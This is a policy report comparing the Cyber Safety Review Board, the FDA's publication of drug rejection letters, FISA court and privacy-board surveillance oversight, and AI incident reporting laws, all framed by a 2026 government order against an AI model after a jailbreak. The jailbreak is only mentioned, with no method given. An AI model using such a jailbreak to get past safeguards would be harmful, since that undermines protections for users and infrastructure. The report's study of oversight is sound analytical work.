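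That month, Microsoft's email service, a major bank's software and the NSA's classified network all failed within six days, and the FAA halted departures at every US airport. Officials tied none of these failures to hackers. Each organisation explained its own failure, but no federal agency published an account of them together. Senator Mark Warner suspected that organisations were rushing to fix flaws that AI had found. Not all the explanations fit that theory, since Microsoft blamed a defect it had introduced in July and the FAA's trouble began during work on a router. The board's founding rules covered any incident that seriously disrupted important systems, so it could have reviewed these failures if someone had assigned them. It might not have done so anyway, because its three reviews had all concerned hackers or a flaw they could exploit.

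Members of Congress introduced two bills in 2026 to create a successor to the Cyber Safety Review Board. In September, Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, proposed an independent Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*). The Senate would confirm its five members for five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. The board would investigate hacks by AI agents against federal systems or critical infrastructure, including near misses, and could subpoena witnesses. Like the NTSB, it would not assign legal blame.

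Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the second bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, on November 17 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). It would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to find the causes of incidents and recommend ways to prevent them. Both bills are in committee and will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes them first. Hanson quotes Robert Silvers, the old board's former chairman, as saying that many in cybersecurity hope the new Congress will take up the matter.

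### How the board did on the five tests

After DHS recused members with conflicts, the board was fairly independent of the companies it reviewed, but not of the government. Officials made up two-thirds of the panel for the Microsoft review, a DHS official chaired it, and the administration could end the board's work without giving a reason. Board members lacked the legal protection against dismissal that NTSB members have.

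The board had good access to evidence as long as companies cooperated. It interviewed Microsoft, its rivals, its customers and the agencies that had investigated the hack, and board members could obtain security clearances. But nobody could make Microsoft explain the delay in correcting its post once the company cited legal privilege. A subpoena might not have helped, since privilege can protect documents from subpoenas.

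The board's clearest strength was its technical competence. Its members knew which questions to ask and could compare Microsoft's design with its competitors'. They did not test the systems themselves, but CISA's staff had reproduced every part of the attack except the forged token, which required the stolen key.

The board published its reasoning in detail but released far less of its evidence than the NTSB would have. Many of the report's notes contain only "Anonymized" or "Microsoft, Board Meeting", so a reader can see that a source exists but cannot check it. Withholding these details probably made companies and agencies more willing to talk.

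The Microsoft review had no deadline. DHS announced it on August 11, 2023, and the report is dated 222 days later. Microsoft began providing its evidence only in November.

### What the board could have done in June 2026

The administration would have determined whether the board examined the dispute over Fable 5. The June jailbreak was a software weakness that nobody had reported using in an attack, but that would not necessarily have ruled out a review, since the board's Log4j review also concerned a vulnerability. The homeland security secretary could have assigned the case at any time, but he probably would not have done so while the president and the commerce secretary were defending the order.

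If the board had reviewed the case, it could have asked Amazon for its report and Anthropic for the prompts and outputs behind its claim that other models could do the same things. It could have asked OpenAI and Google how their own safeguards handled those requests, as it had asked Google and Amazon about signing keys. If one of the companies had privately stopped believing its public statement, as Microsoft had, an interview might have revealed it. Members with security clearances could also have read the NSA's assessment and said publicly whether it supported the officials' claims.

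The board would have needed new recusals from employees of Amazon, Google and OpenAI, because all three companies had a commercial interest in the result. ONCD and the NSA would have posed a bigger difficulty, because both had seats on the board and both had a part in the government's handling of Anthropic's models. Their officials' participation would have given Anthropic good reason to distrust the result, but the board would have lost some of its best access to secret evidence if they had stood aside.

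The board could not have compelled Lutnick to explain his evidence, ruled on whether the order was lawful, or restored anyone's access. It would also have been far too slow. At the pace of the Microsoft review, it would have started receiving evidence from Anthropic in September and reported in January 2027, more than six months after Fable came back.

The two bills would fix only some of these problems. Markey's board could issue subpoenas, but it would mainly investigate hacks by AI agents, and Amazon's researchers had only tested a model. His bill also mentions weaknesses in the AI supply chain, which might be broad enough to cover a jailbreak. However, it would have the board coordinate with Lutnick, the secretary of commerce. The ROOT CAUSE Act would put its board inside CISA, which is at least outside the Commerce Department.

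## Rejected medicines and the publication of FDA decision letters

The Cyber Safety Review Board took seven months to establish and report that Microsoft's account of a hack lacked evidence. By contrast, when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declines to approve a medicine, it has already written down its reasons, so publishing them would let anyone check the company's account of the decision. The FDA generally kept these reasons confidential for decades but began publishing them in 2025, which makes it possible to compare what the public hears about a government decision with and without disclosure.

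### The complete response letter

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States sends the FDA an application with its trial results and manufacturing details. If the agency decides it cannot approve the application in its current form, it sends a complete response letter. According to FDA's *Complete Response Letters*, the letter describes the specific deficiencies reviewers found and may recommend ways to fix them. The FDA later approves many of these drugs.

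The FDA long treated even the existence of a pending application as confidential. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists the few ways the contents of a decision letter could become public. Someone could obtain a redacted copy under FOIA, the company could describe the letter, or the FDA could include it in the approval file if it later approved the drug. If the company gave up on the drug, its press release was often the only public account of the letter.

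The FDA did not correct these accounts. In *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA*, a report from a consumer group, Ulrich and Lurie (2025) say they know of no case in which the agency corrected a company's misrepresentation of data during a review. The FDA held that a correction would have confirmed that the application existed. In BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, recalled a company that kept insisting it needed more clarity about why the FDA had rejected its drug. When Baral obtained the rejection letter and the minutes of the company's meetings with the agency, she found that the FDA's position had been clear and consistent.

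### What companies left out

Peter Lurie, then an associate commissioner at the FDA, and five colleagues used their access to the confidential letters to measure how much companies disclosed. Their study, published in the medical journal BMJ in June 2015, covered 61 letters from August 2008 to June 2013. Of these, 48 were about conventional drugs and 13 were about biologics, such as vaccines and antibodies.

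The researchers split each letter into separate statements of what was wrong with the application. If the FDA found a drug unsafe, ineffective and badly manufactured, its letter would contain three such statements (Gaffney, 2015, *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*). The researchers then looked for a press release about the letter and compared the two. A statement in the letter counted as matched if any statement in the release covered the same issue. That standard was generous to the companies, since a release could cover an issue without repeating what the FDA had found.

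| What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|
| All of the FDA's reasons that a press release matched | 93 of 687 (14%) |
| Reasons about whether the drug works | 30 of 191 (16%) |
| Reasons about safety | 22 of 150 (15%) |
| Letters calling for a new clinical trial where the release mentioned it | 19 of 32 (59%) |
| Letters reporting more deaths among treated patients where the release mentioned it | 1 of 7 |
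| Letters with no press release at all | 11 of 61 (18%) |
| Press releases that matched none of the FDA's reasons | 13 |

For 24 of the 61 letters, then, the public learned none of the FDA's reasons from a press release. The average letter contained about eleven reasons, and the median press release gave one of them. Companies were more willing to mention a new trial, and Clinical Informatics News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) suggests this was because it let them say they had a clear path forward.

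The finding about deaths is the most worrying. A higher death rate in a trial can be due to chance, so it does not prove that any of the seven drugs killed people. But a patient deciding whether to join another trial of the same drug would surely want to know about the higher rate. Lurie also said in an email quoted by The Rheumatologist that only a minority of the releases clearly stated that the company could not start selling the drug.

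Karst and Torrente (2015), in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, a post on a blog by lawyers who advise drug companies, objected that the researchers had not asked which of the 687 reasons were material. This is a fair criticism of the 14% figure, because a letter may include minor manufacturing queries. But companies disclosed only 15% of the reasons about safety and effectiveness, against 12% of the others, so minor queries probably don't explain much of the nondisclosure. Karst and Torrente also pointed out that the researchers worked for the FDA, which had wanted to publish the letters for years. Nobody outside the FDA could check the researchers' work, since the letters were secret.

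Lurie and his colleagues measured omissions and did not count false statements or ask whether the FDA's reasons were correct. The 14% figure therefore doesn't apply directly to the dispute over Fable 5, in which both sides talked to reporters and contradicted each other. Still, many of these companies left out important reasons even though shareholders could sue them for misleading statements. An official who anonymously describes a secret order to a reporter doesn't face that risk.

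Companies disclosed even less when the FDA declined to review their applications at all. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 103 letters of this kind. The applicants announced 16 of the letters and disclosed 5% of the FDA's reasons.

### Publication from 2025

An FDA task force had proposed publishing the letters in 2010. The eye-care company Bausch+Lomb warned that this could reveal how companies design their trials, while the drug company GSK gave qualified support. The agency did not act. Scott Gottlieb, who became commissioner in 2017, supported publication at his confirmation hearing but then decided against it. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* quotes his later explanation: "Issue for us was never industry objections; it was FDA resources." Removing the confidential parts would have taken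 too many staff.

Commissioner Marty Makary released more than 200 letters in July 2025. All of them concerned products that the FDA had later approved, and most were already public in the approval files, according to Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*. The FDA went further on September 4 by releasing 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promising to publish new letters "promptly". It redacts trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details, but not the company's name.

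The FDA has not said how many days "promptly" means, and its database page lists the update frequency as "Infrequently". It published two recent letters fairly quickly. Summit Therapeutics received one about its lung cancer drug ivonescimab on November 13, 2026, and Capricor Therapeutics received one about a cell therapy for muscular dystrophy a week later. Both were online by December 2, according to Hobbs (2026) in *Watchdog Wednesday*, so the FDA published the first within 19 days and the second within about 12.

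The policy has been unstable, however. The FDA stopped publishing new letters in April 2026 after an unnamed drug company petitioned against the practice. The agency confirmed the pause in July and resumed publication days later. On November 12, the trade press article *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported another apparent pause. If there was one, it ended within three weeks. Makary, one of the policy's strongest supporters, had already resigned by then.

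### Industry's objections

The petitioner wants the FDA to notify a company before publishing its letter and give it ten days to object, according to Pharm Exec's *FDA Pauses Release of New CRL’s Following Citizen’s Petition* (2026). The petitioner also complains that the FDA left confidential details visible in earlier letters, as Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026) reports. Advance notice seems reasonable, since the company knows best which details a rival could use. The European Medicines Agency, which usually publishes its reasons for refusals, requires applicants to justify each redaction they request and then decides which to accept. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*, describes a proposal for the FDA to do the same, with a publication deadline and a short neutral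 summary whenever redactions make a letter unreadable.

The petitioner also argues that the practice is unlawful. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, agrees in the case of unapproved drugs. She argued at a conference in June that publishing those letters violates the FDA's own regulations, according to RAPS's *Expert*. The FDA relies on FOIA and existing drug law, but even Ulrich and Lurie, who want the agency to publish much more, call the current legal basis "unclear". The FDA's own actions also suggest that its existing powers are open to doubt. It has asked Congress for explicit authority. It also planned to propose a rule in October 2026 that would end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*.

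Companies also fear that competitors will learn from the letters. Redaction cannot fully prevent this, because a rival will still see that a drug failed and roughly why. The FDA considers that a benefit, since other developers can avoid repeating the mistake.

### Effects so far

Baral thinks companies now disclose more about rejections, but she had not seen anyone measure it. The other evidence is mostly examples. In February 2026, Disc Medicine published the FDA's letter when it announced that the agency had rejected its drug for a rare disease. The law firm Debevoise warned companies in *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026) that investors may compare their statements with the FDA's letter and cite any discrepancies in lawsuits. That risk gives companies a good reason to be more careful, whether or not they approve of the policy.

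In its announcement, Summit told investors that the FDA wanted a statistically significant improvement in overall survival, and added that no approved treatment in this setting had shown one. Hobbs reads this as a hint that the FDA had changed its requirement. Before 2025, investors would have had to rely on Summit's account of the FDA's position, but outsiders can now check that account against the FDA's letter.

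Someone could repeat the 2015 study on letters sent since September 2025, this time with data that outsiders could check. This would be useful because analysts may mainly remember the companies that disclosed the most.

Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that the FDA will write its decision letters differently now that it knows the public will read them. If reviewers become more guarded, companies will get less useful advice. The FDA still keeps much secret, including the minutes of its meetings with companies, its reasons for suspending clinical trials and its letters rejecting medical devices.

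### How a company can contest a rejection

A company that thinks the FDA has got the science wrong can appeal through formal dispute resolution. The appeal goes to an official senior to the one who signed the letter and, if that fails, to the next level up. The FDA aims to answer each appeal within 30 days, based on the evidence the original reviewers had. Livornese, Ellison and Torrente (2018), in *Putting the “Complete” Back into Complete Response Letters*, argue that a company needs to understand the deficiencies quickly and fully in order to appeal. Anthropic says Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern, which would have made it hard to write an appeal in June.

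The company can also ask the FDA to put a scientific dispute to an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts that normally meets in public. Ulrich and Lurie note that these meetings can reveal large amounts of data that would otherwise stay private, though the FDA takes relatively few unapproved products to a committee. The agency usually follows the committee's advice but doesn't have to. BioCentury's *FDA’s budget proposal include policy wish list* (2026) reported that the FDA asked Congress in April to remove industry members from the committees. That would make the panels more independent of drug companies, but the FDA would still choose when to convene them and what to ask.

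### A public record but no independent judge

The arrangement isn't independent, because the FDA makes the decision, writes the letter, chooses the redactions and hears the appeal. Publication lets outsiders compare the company's account with the agency's, but it doesn't show which is right. An advisory committee comes closest to a neutral judge, but its advice isn't binding.

The FDA does very well on access to evidence and technical competence. It can refuse to approve a drug until the company supplies the data it wants, and its reviewers assess such data for a living. Outsiders get much less, because a decision letter describes the data without including the full results. A statistician who doubts the FDA's reading of a trial may be unable to check it.

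The letters give detailed reasons, and publishing them is the arrangement's clearest improvement on the June order. The FDA also works to target dates for its reviews and appeals, but it has no deadline for publishing the letters. Officials can stop publishing without changing any rule, as they did from April to July.

### Publishing an order against an AI model

Lutnick's June 12 letter contained almost no facts, so the Commerce Department could not have copied the FDA just by posting it with a few lines blacked out. The FDA's policy works because its reviewers already write out their reasons for the company. Commerce would first have to write out its own reasons, and could then publish most of them.

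| Part of the order | What officials could publish | What they could black out |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis and scope | The powers used, the model and version, the start date and who loses access | Nothing |
| The problem found | What the model did, how serious officials thought it was, and whether they found the same behaviour in other models | Working prompts and details of the safeguards |
| The evidence | Which agency ran tests, when it ran them and what it concluded | Intelligence sources, customers' names and, if it asked, the company that reported the flaw |
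| Conditions for lifting the order | What the company must change, and who decides whether it has done so | Test details that would let a company tune its model to pass |

A written list of the conditions would have been especially useful in June, when officials gave different ones. Anthropic would have known which it had to satisfy, and everyone else could have seen whether officials later changed their minds.

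An AI order would need heavier redaction than most drug letters, because it could contain details that help someone break into a hospital's computers. But the FDA redacts trade secrets and publishes the rest of a letter, whereas ONCD withheld every page of its records on the AI review framework.

Commerce would also have to publish faster than the FDA. The June order lasted 18 days, and the FDA may have taken 19 days to publish Summit's letter. Even a ten-day notice period would have taken up more than half of the time the order was in force. Officials could give the company a day to propose redactions, then publish a short letter straight away. The first letter would probably contain little test evidence, because Lutnick acted within about a day of Jassy's warning, whereas the FDA spends months on a drug. Officials could add the results once CAISI and the NSA had finished testing.

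## Secret surveillance programmes and the bodies cleared to review them

Publishing a lightly redacted order does little to settle a dispute if the main evidence is secret. In June 2026, for example, the NSA held out against Fable 5's return, and nobody outside the government can check why. One objection to a neutral forum is that the government would trust only its own agencies with such evidence, so the forum would never see it.

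Since 1978, the United States has let people outside its intelligence agencies review secret surveillance. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules on requests to conduct foreign intelligence surveillance in the United States. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board studies and reports on counterterrorism programmes. Members of both can read classified files, and both reviewed the NSA's mass collection of Americans' telephone records. The court approved the collection for seven years without publishing its reasons. The board's published report contradicted much of what officials had said about the programme's value.

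### One-sided hearings

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court after revelations that officials had abused warrantless wiretapping in the name of national security. The Chief Justice picks its eleven judges from sitting federal trial judges, who serve seven-year terms and keep hearing ordinary cases in their home districts. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) describes how the court's judges worked at the time.

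Only the government appeared before the court's judges. Justice Department lawyers normally sent the court a draft application a week ahead. The court's lawyers looked for weaknesses in it and questioned the department by telephone. The judge on duty then indicated whether to expect approval, and the government could revise or withdraw the application.

An ordinary judge also hears only one side before issuing a search warrant, but someone whose house the police search knows about it and can challenge the warrant later. Targets of foreign intelligence surveillance rarely find out, and as of 2014, apparently no criminal defendant had ever obtained the documents used to justify it.

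Critics often call the court a rubber stamp because of its high approval rate. The board pointed out that judges approve an even higher share of wiretaps in criminal cases, and that the court's questions led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters it received between July and September 2013. The judges and their staff therefore appear to read applications carefully, but these figures don't show what the judges would have decided after hearing an opponent.

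The lack of an opposing side became more serious in 2004, when the government began asking the court to approve whole programmes. The first programme collected data about who was communicating with whom on the internet. The telephone programme followed in 2006. Former judges told the board they were comfortable hearing only government lawyers on individual requests, but would have made much better decisions about new programmes if they had heard opposing views.

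### Outside advisers and the duty to publish

The board proposed a panel of private lawyers with security clearances who could argue against the government in important cases. Congress adopted a weaker version in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. The court must keep a list of at least five outside advisers with expertise in areas such as privacy, intelligence collection or communications technology. When an application raises a novel or significant question of law, the judge must appoint one of them unless the judge finds that an appointment would not be appropriate. The adviser can read the secret papers that the judge considers relevant. The board also wanted its advocates to be able to request an appeal, but under the Act the judges decide whether to refer a question to a higher court.

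The Act also requires the Director of National Intelligence to review the court's significant opinions and publish as much of them as practicable. Officials can black out passages. If they withhold an entire opinion to protect national security, they must publish a summary of how the court interpreted the law.

Officials do not always publish the court's rulings on time. On March 17, 2026, the court renewed a programme under Section 702, a law that lets intelligence agencies make American technology companies hand over the communications of foreigners abroad. Rijo (2026), in *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*, reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington nonprofit, sued on November 24 to obtain the ruling. According to its complaint, the government had 180 days to release the ruling and missed the September 13 deadline. The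 director's office agreed in October to handle the group's request quickly, then stopped answering its emails.

A senator has said that the court "found major compliance problems", but the public cannot see what they were, even as Congress decides whether to renew Section 702. Because of the deadline, the nonprofit can ask a judge to enforce a specific duty, which Protect Democracy could not do when it sued for the AI review framework.

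### The claim about 54 plots

The public learned of the telephone programme on June 5, 2013, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the agency was collecting nearly all the call records of certain US telephone companies. The records listed which numbers had been in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The leaks also revealed the Section 702 programme, which collects the content of messages and calls.

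On June 18, General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, said the two programmes had foiled some 50 terrorist plots worldwide, including one against the New York Stock Exchange (Dozier, 2013, *NSA director defends surveillance, says Wall Street plot foiled*). The Daily Herald's *Surveillance prevented 54 terror cases, NSA says* reported his later breakdown of 54 cases. Of these, 42 were disrupted plots, and the other 12 concerned people identified as having given material support to terrorist groups. Only 13 of the 54 had a link to the United States.

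Some politicians dropped these distinctions. *Claim on “Attacks Thwarted” by NSA Spreads Despite Lack of Evidence* quotes Representative Joe Heck crediting Section 215 alone with thwarting "54 terrorist plots against the US (and counting)". Heck was defending the telephone programme against an amendment to end it, which the House narrowly defeated. Alexander was usually more careful. ProPublica's *How the NSA’s Claim on Thwarted Terrorist Plots Has Spread* found that he tended to say the programmes had "contributed to our understanding", although the NSA's statements as a whole were inconsistent.

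The claim for the telephone programme shrank after senators questioned it. Patrick Leahy, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, said the list of cases given to Congress did not show dozens of foiled plots, let alone 54. The NSA's deputy director told the committee that telephone surveillance had contributed 12 times, according to AP's *Leahy, NSA Clash Over Number Of Thwarted Plots*. The Washington Times (2013) reported that Alexander conceded in October that the telephone database had foiled only one or perhaps two plots.

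### What the board found

Congress made the board an independent agency in 2007. Its five members were to be confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from the same party, but it had no members until August 2012. When thirteen senators asked it in June 2013 for an unclassified report on the two programmes, its chairman had been in office for two weeks.

Board members received classified briefings from the NSA, the FBI, the CIA and other agencies. They read secret court opinions and inspectors' reports, and watched the NSA demonstrate the telephone database. They also spoke to companies that had handed over records, and held a public workshop and a public hearing.

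Only 12 of the 54 cases involved the telephone programme. For each, the board asked what the records had achieved and whether investigators could have got the same result by requesting only a suspect's records. The table shows how the board classified the 12 cases, some of which fell into more than one category.

| What the telephone records did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
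| Indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no US link | 5 |
| Helped investigators set priorities in an urgent case | 4 |
| Arguably identified an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect was in the United States | 0 |
| Directly helped to discover a plot | 0 |
| Directly helped to disrupt a plot | 0 |

The Stock Exchange plot shows why it mattered which programme got the credit. The NSA was monitoring an extremist in Yemen over the internet when it found a connection to someone in Kansas City. The FBI followed this up and uncovered the plot in its very early stages. The NSA searched the telephone records only after that, and the numbers it passed on matched what the FBI had found by other means. Alexander could fairly credit NSA surveillance with helping expose the plot, but the telephone programme had added nothing of unique value.

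The telephone records arguably identified only one suspect, Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man who had sent money to Al Shabaab, a Somali militant group. The board thought the FBI might have found him anyway, because his number had already come up in other investigations. In 2020, a federal appeals court that had read the classified record in his case suggested that officials had publicly overstated the telephone records' role in his prosecution.

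The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded that the telephone programme had not made "a concrete difference" to the result of any counterterrorism investigation into a threat against the United States. This is strong evidence against the programme because the board reviewed 12 cases that officials had chosen as success stories. The board's view of what the FBI would have found without the records is less certain, because nobody can rerun those investigations.

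The board judged Section 702 very differently in a separate report that July. The Washington Times (2014) reported that information from the programme was "the initial catalyst" in about 30 of the cases the board reviewed and supported existing investigations in about 20 more. Combining the two programmes had therefore made the telephone programme look far more useful than it was.

### The dissents and the official reply

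Three of the five members also concluded that the telephone programme was unlawful and should end. Section 215 let the FBI obtain records relevant to an investigation, but the NSA was collecting almost everyone's records before any particular investigation needed them.

Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook dissented on both points. They considered the government's reading of the law reasonable, and Brand thought the courts should decide whether the programme was legal. She also argued that the value of a preventive programme does not depend on whether it has already stopped an attack, because investigators might need the records urgently in the next major plot. Brand thought the records could have helped prevent the September 11 attacks, because one of the hijackers had telephoned an Al Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The majority answered that the NSA already knew the safe house's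 number and could have asked telephone companies for records of calls to and from it. The CIA also knew about the hijacker but had not told the FBI.

Cook thought the majority gave too little weight to uses such as ruling out a US link, but she agreed that the government had not shown that the programme, as designed, justified its risks to privacy. Both dissenters supported immediate limits on the programme, including a shorter storage period. Neither named a plot that the telephone records had stopped, so they mainly disagreed with the majority about the value of an emergency capability.

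The White House responded the same day in *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jay Carney, 1/23/2014* (2014). Carney rejected the board's legal conclusion and noted that 15 judges of the surveillance court had approved the programme on 36 occasions. Those judges had heard only the government's side, which makes their approval weaker support. He also cited two ordinary federal courts, where opponents could argue their case, though Brand acknowledged that another federal judge had found the programme probably unconstitutional.

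Carney called the programme "a useful tool" that worked with others. When a reporter asked him to name one plot it had helped prevent, he referred the question to the intelligence director's office.

President Obama had already received a draft of the board's conclusions. Six days before the report came out, he announced that he would end the programme in its existing form and require a court order for searches of the records, as the board had recommended. In May 2015, the federal appeals court in New York also held that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. Congress voted to end the bulk collection the following month.

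### Secret law and missing information

The surveillance court approved the telephone programme in May 2006 but issued no opinion explaining its legal reasoning until August 2013, after the leak. In the meantime, Congress extended Section 215 twice. People reading the statute had little reason to think it allowed the NSA to collect most of the country's call records.

Cook argued that secrecy was acceptable because officials had briefed the relevant members of Congress and obtained the court's approval. The majority wanted the government to publish its interpretation of any law behind a continuing programme that affects Americans, while keeping operational details secret. Explaining how Section 215 allowed bulk collection would have revealed that bulk collection existed, but without that explanation, voters could not object and most outside lawyers could not point out the weaknesses in the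 government's argument.

Both the court and the board depended on the government to tell them about problems. The court learned of violations of its rules from the government. Brand took this as evidence that oversight worked, since officials had reported and corrected the violations before the leak. That is fair for the reported violations, but the court had little way of discovering any that officials missed or concealed.

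The board said the intelligence agencies had cooperated fully. However, it began its study only after the leak, and it recommended that the attorney general send it copies of the court's significant decisions. Nothing in its experience shows that it could have revealed a programme officials still wanted to keep secret.

### The removal of board members

In January 2025, President Trump dismissed the board's three Democratic members, Sharon Bradford Franklin, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc. Franklin's term was due to end that week. The dismissals left only Beth Williams, a Republican. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Fires Democrats from Privacy Oversight Board* reported that the board needs three members to begin an investigation or report. The Record reported that staff could continue work the board had already approved.

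Felten and LeBlanc sued, and a federal judge ruled in May that their dismissals were unlawful. The board's statute does not explicitly protect members from dismissal, but the judge held that letting the president dismiss them at will would conflict with Congress's design for a nonpartisan, expert body. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) quotes the White House's reply that the president may remove people "who exercise his executive authority".

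The D.C. Circuit (2025) suspended the ruling in July while it considered the government's appeal. In October it put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about a dismissed member of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The Supreme Court (2026) ruled for Trump on June 29, 2026.

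That ruling makes the board members' case harder to win. The trade commissioner lost even though, as Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules Independent Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) explains, a statute allowed removal only on the same grounds that apply to NTSB members. The board's members have no such wording. They can still argue that, unlike regulators, they only investigate and advise, and so do not exercise the president's authority. The appeal seems to have been pending in November, when James (2026) urged the court to side with the members in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, published by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute.

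If Felten and LeBlanc won their case now, only LeBlanc could return to the board, because Felten's right to remain expired in January 2026. LeBlanc's term runs until 2028, but he and Williams would still be one member short of a quorum. Unless enough new members join, the board cannot begin a new study of Section 702 for Congress to use in deciding whether to renew that law.

### The court and the board compared

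| Test | Surveillance court | Oversight board |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Strong. The president cannot dismiss the judges, though the Chief Justice alone chooses them. | Good in 2014, when members contradicted the administration. Weak since the dismissals. |
| Access to evidence | Good for what the government submits, poor for what it leaves out. | Very good in 2014, with the agencies' cooperation. |
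| Technical competence | Strong on surveillance law. Technical evidence comes mainly from the government, though judges can now appoint outside advisers. | Good enough to test the claims about the 12 cases. Members saw the database in use and consulted technologists. |
| Published reasoned finding | Poor before 2013. Better since 2015, but officials decide what to black out. | Excellent in 2014. The report sets out detailed reasons and both dissents. |
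| Deadline | Quick decisions, but publication can be late. | None. The telephone report took about seven months. |

The court's record is weakest on disputes that need a public answer, because its main job is to decide whether surveillance may go ahead. The board was better suited to checking the claim about 54 plots. Its members could also disagree in public after reading the same secret files, which gave readers some protection against a one-sided account.

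### How to publish a finding without the secret evidence

The board described four of the 12 cases in detail, all of which officials had already discussed in public. For the other eight, it published only the category and a general account of what the records had contributed, so readers had to trust the board about them. But two members outside the majority had the same access and strong reasons to point out any important success the majority had missed, and they did not name any.

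The board also let the intelligence agencies check its draft account of the programme's effectiveness for factual errors, without showing them its conclusions. Officials then reviewed the report for classified information. The board stated that none of the resulting changes had affected its analysis or recommendations, which is useful to readers who cannot see what officials removed.

If a finding depends on details that must stay secret, reviewers can write a public report and a longer classified one. The board's statute lets it put secret material in a classified annex. But the public version may omit the most important fact. In July 2009, the inspectors general of five agencies published a short report on the surveillance that President Bush had authorised after September 11, and gave Congress a much longer classified version. The public report mentioned "other intelligence activities"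 without revealing that these included the mass collection of telephone records, so readers could not tell how much they were missing. Reviewers should at least state in the public version whether anything they left out would change its conclusions.

A lawyer or technical expert with a security clearance can also challenge the government's evidence in a closed hearing, as the surveillance court's advisers do. This gives the judge an opposing argument without making the evidence public. But the advocate usually cannot discuss that evidence with the person or company it concerns, and so may miss an innocent explanation that only that person or company could give. For example, an advocate who saw secret intelligence about an AI company's customers usually could not ask the company who those customers were.

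## AI incident reporting laws in the EU, California and New York

The surveillance court and the oversight board reviewed files that government agencies already held, but after an AI incident, the company usually holds most of the evidence. An authority may not learn that anything happened unless the company reports it. The EU, California and New York have passed laws requiring AI companies to report certain incidents. These laws would not have required a report about the June jailbreak, and they don't make anyone responsible for deciding between a company's account and a government's.

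### Which duties apply in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has two separate reporting duties. One is for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in education or justice and safety components of regulated products. The other is for general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". This category is for the most capable models and almost certainly includes Fable 5. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) on the high-risk duty explicitly excludes the duty for general-purpose models.

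The duty to report incidents involving high-risk AI systems has had little effect so far. The European Union's *Article 73*, which sets out the duty, was due to apply from August 2, 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. Those rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed areas such as education, and from August 2, 2028 to systems in regulated products. The regulation did not change Article 73's date, so the reporting duty may formally be in force, but it is unclear which companies it binds until the classification rules apply. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, treats the obligations for high-risk systems as delayed.

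The duty for general-purpose models has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Fable had returned to the market a month before enforcement began.

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

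The federal government may still override both state laws. President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation days before Hochul first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, according to National Law Review. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Perez's *The Law of Stop* still described state AI laws as imposing reporting duties in October 2026, which suggests that neither Congress nor a court had overridden them by then. Both states can also accept reports made under an equivalent federal rule, if one exists.

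| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force? | Formally, but with little effect before December 2027 | Yes | Yes | From January 1, 2027 |
| Who reports | The system's provider | Providers of models with systemic risk | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Developers of similar models |
| Who receives the report | National regulators, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
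| Deadline | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for the most serious disruptions | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger |
| What the public gets | No reports, but some enforcement decisions | No reports | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Yearly reports from 2028 |
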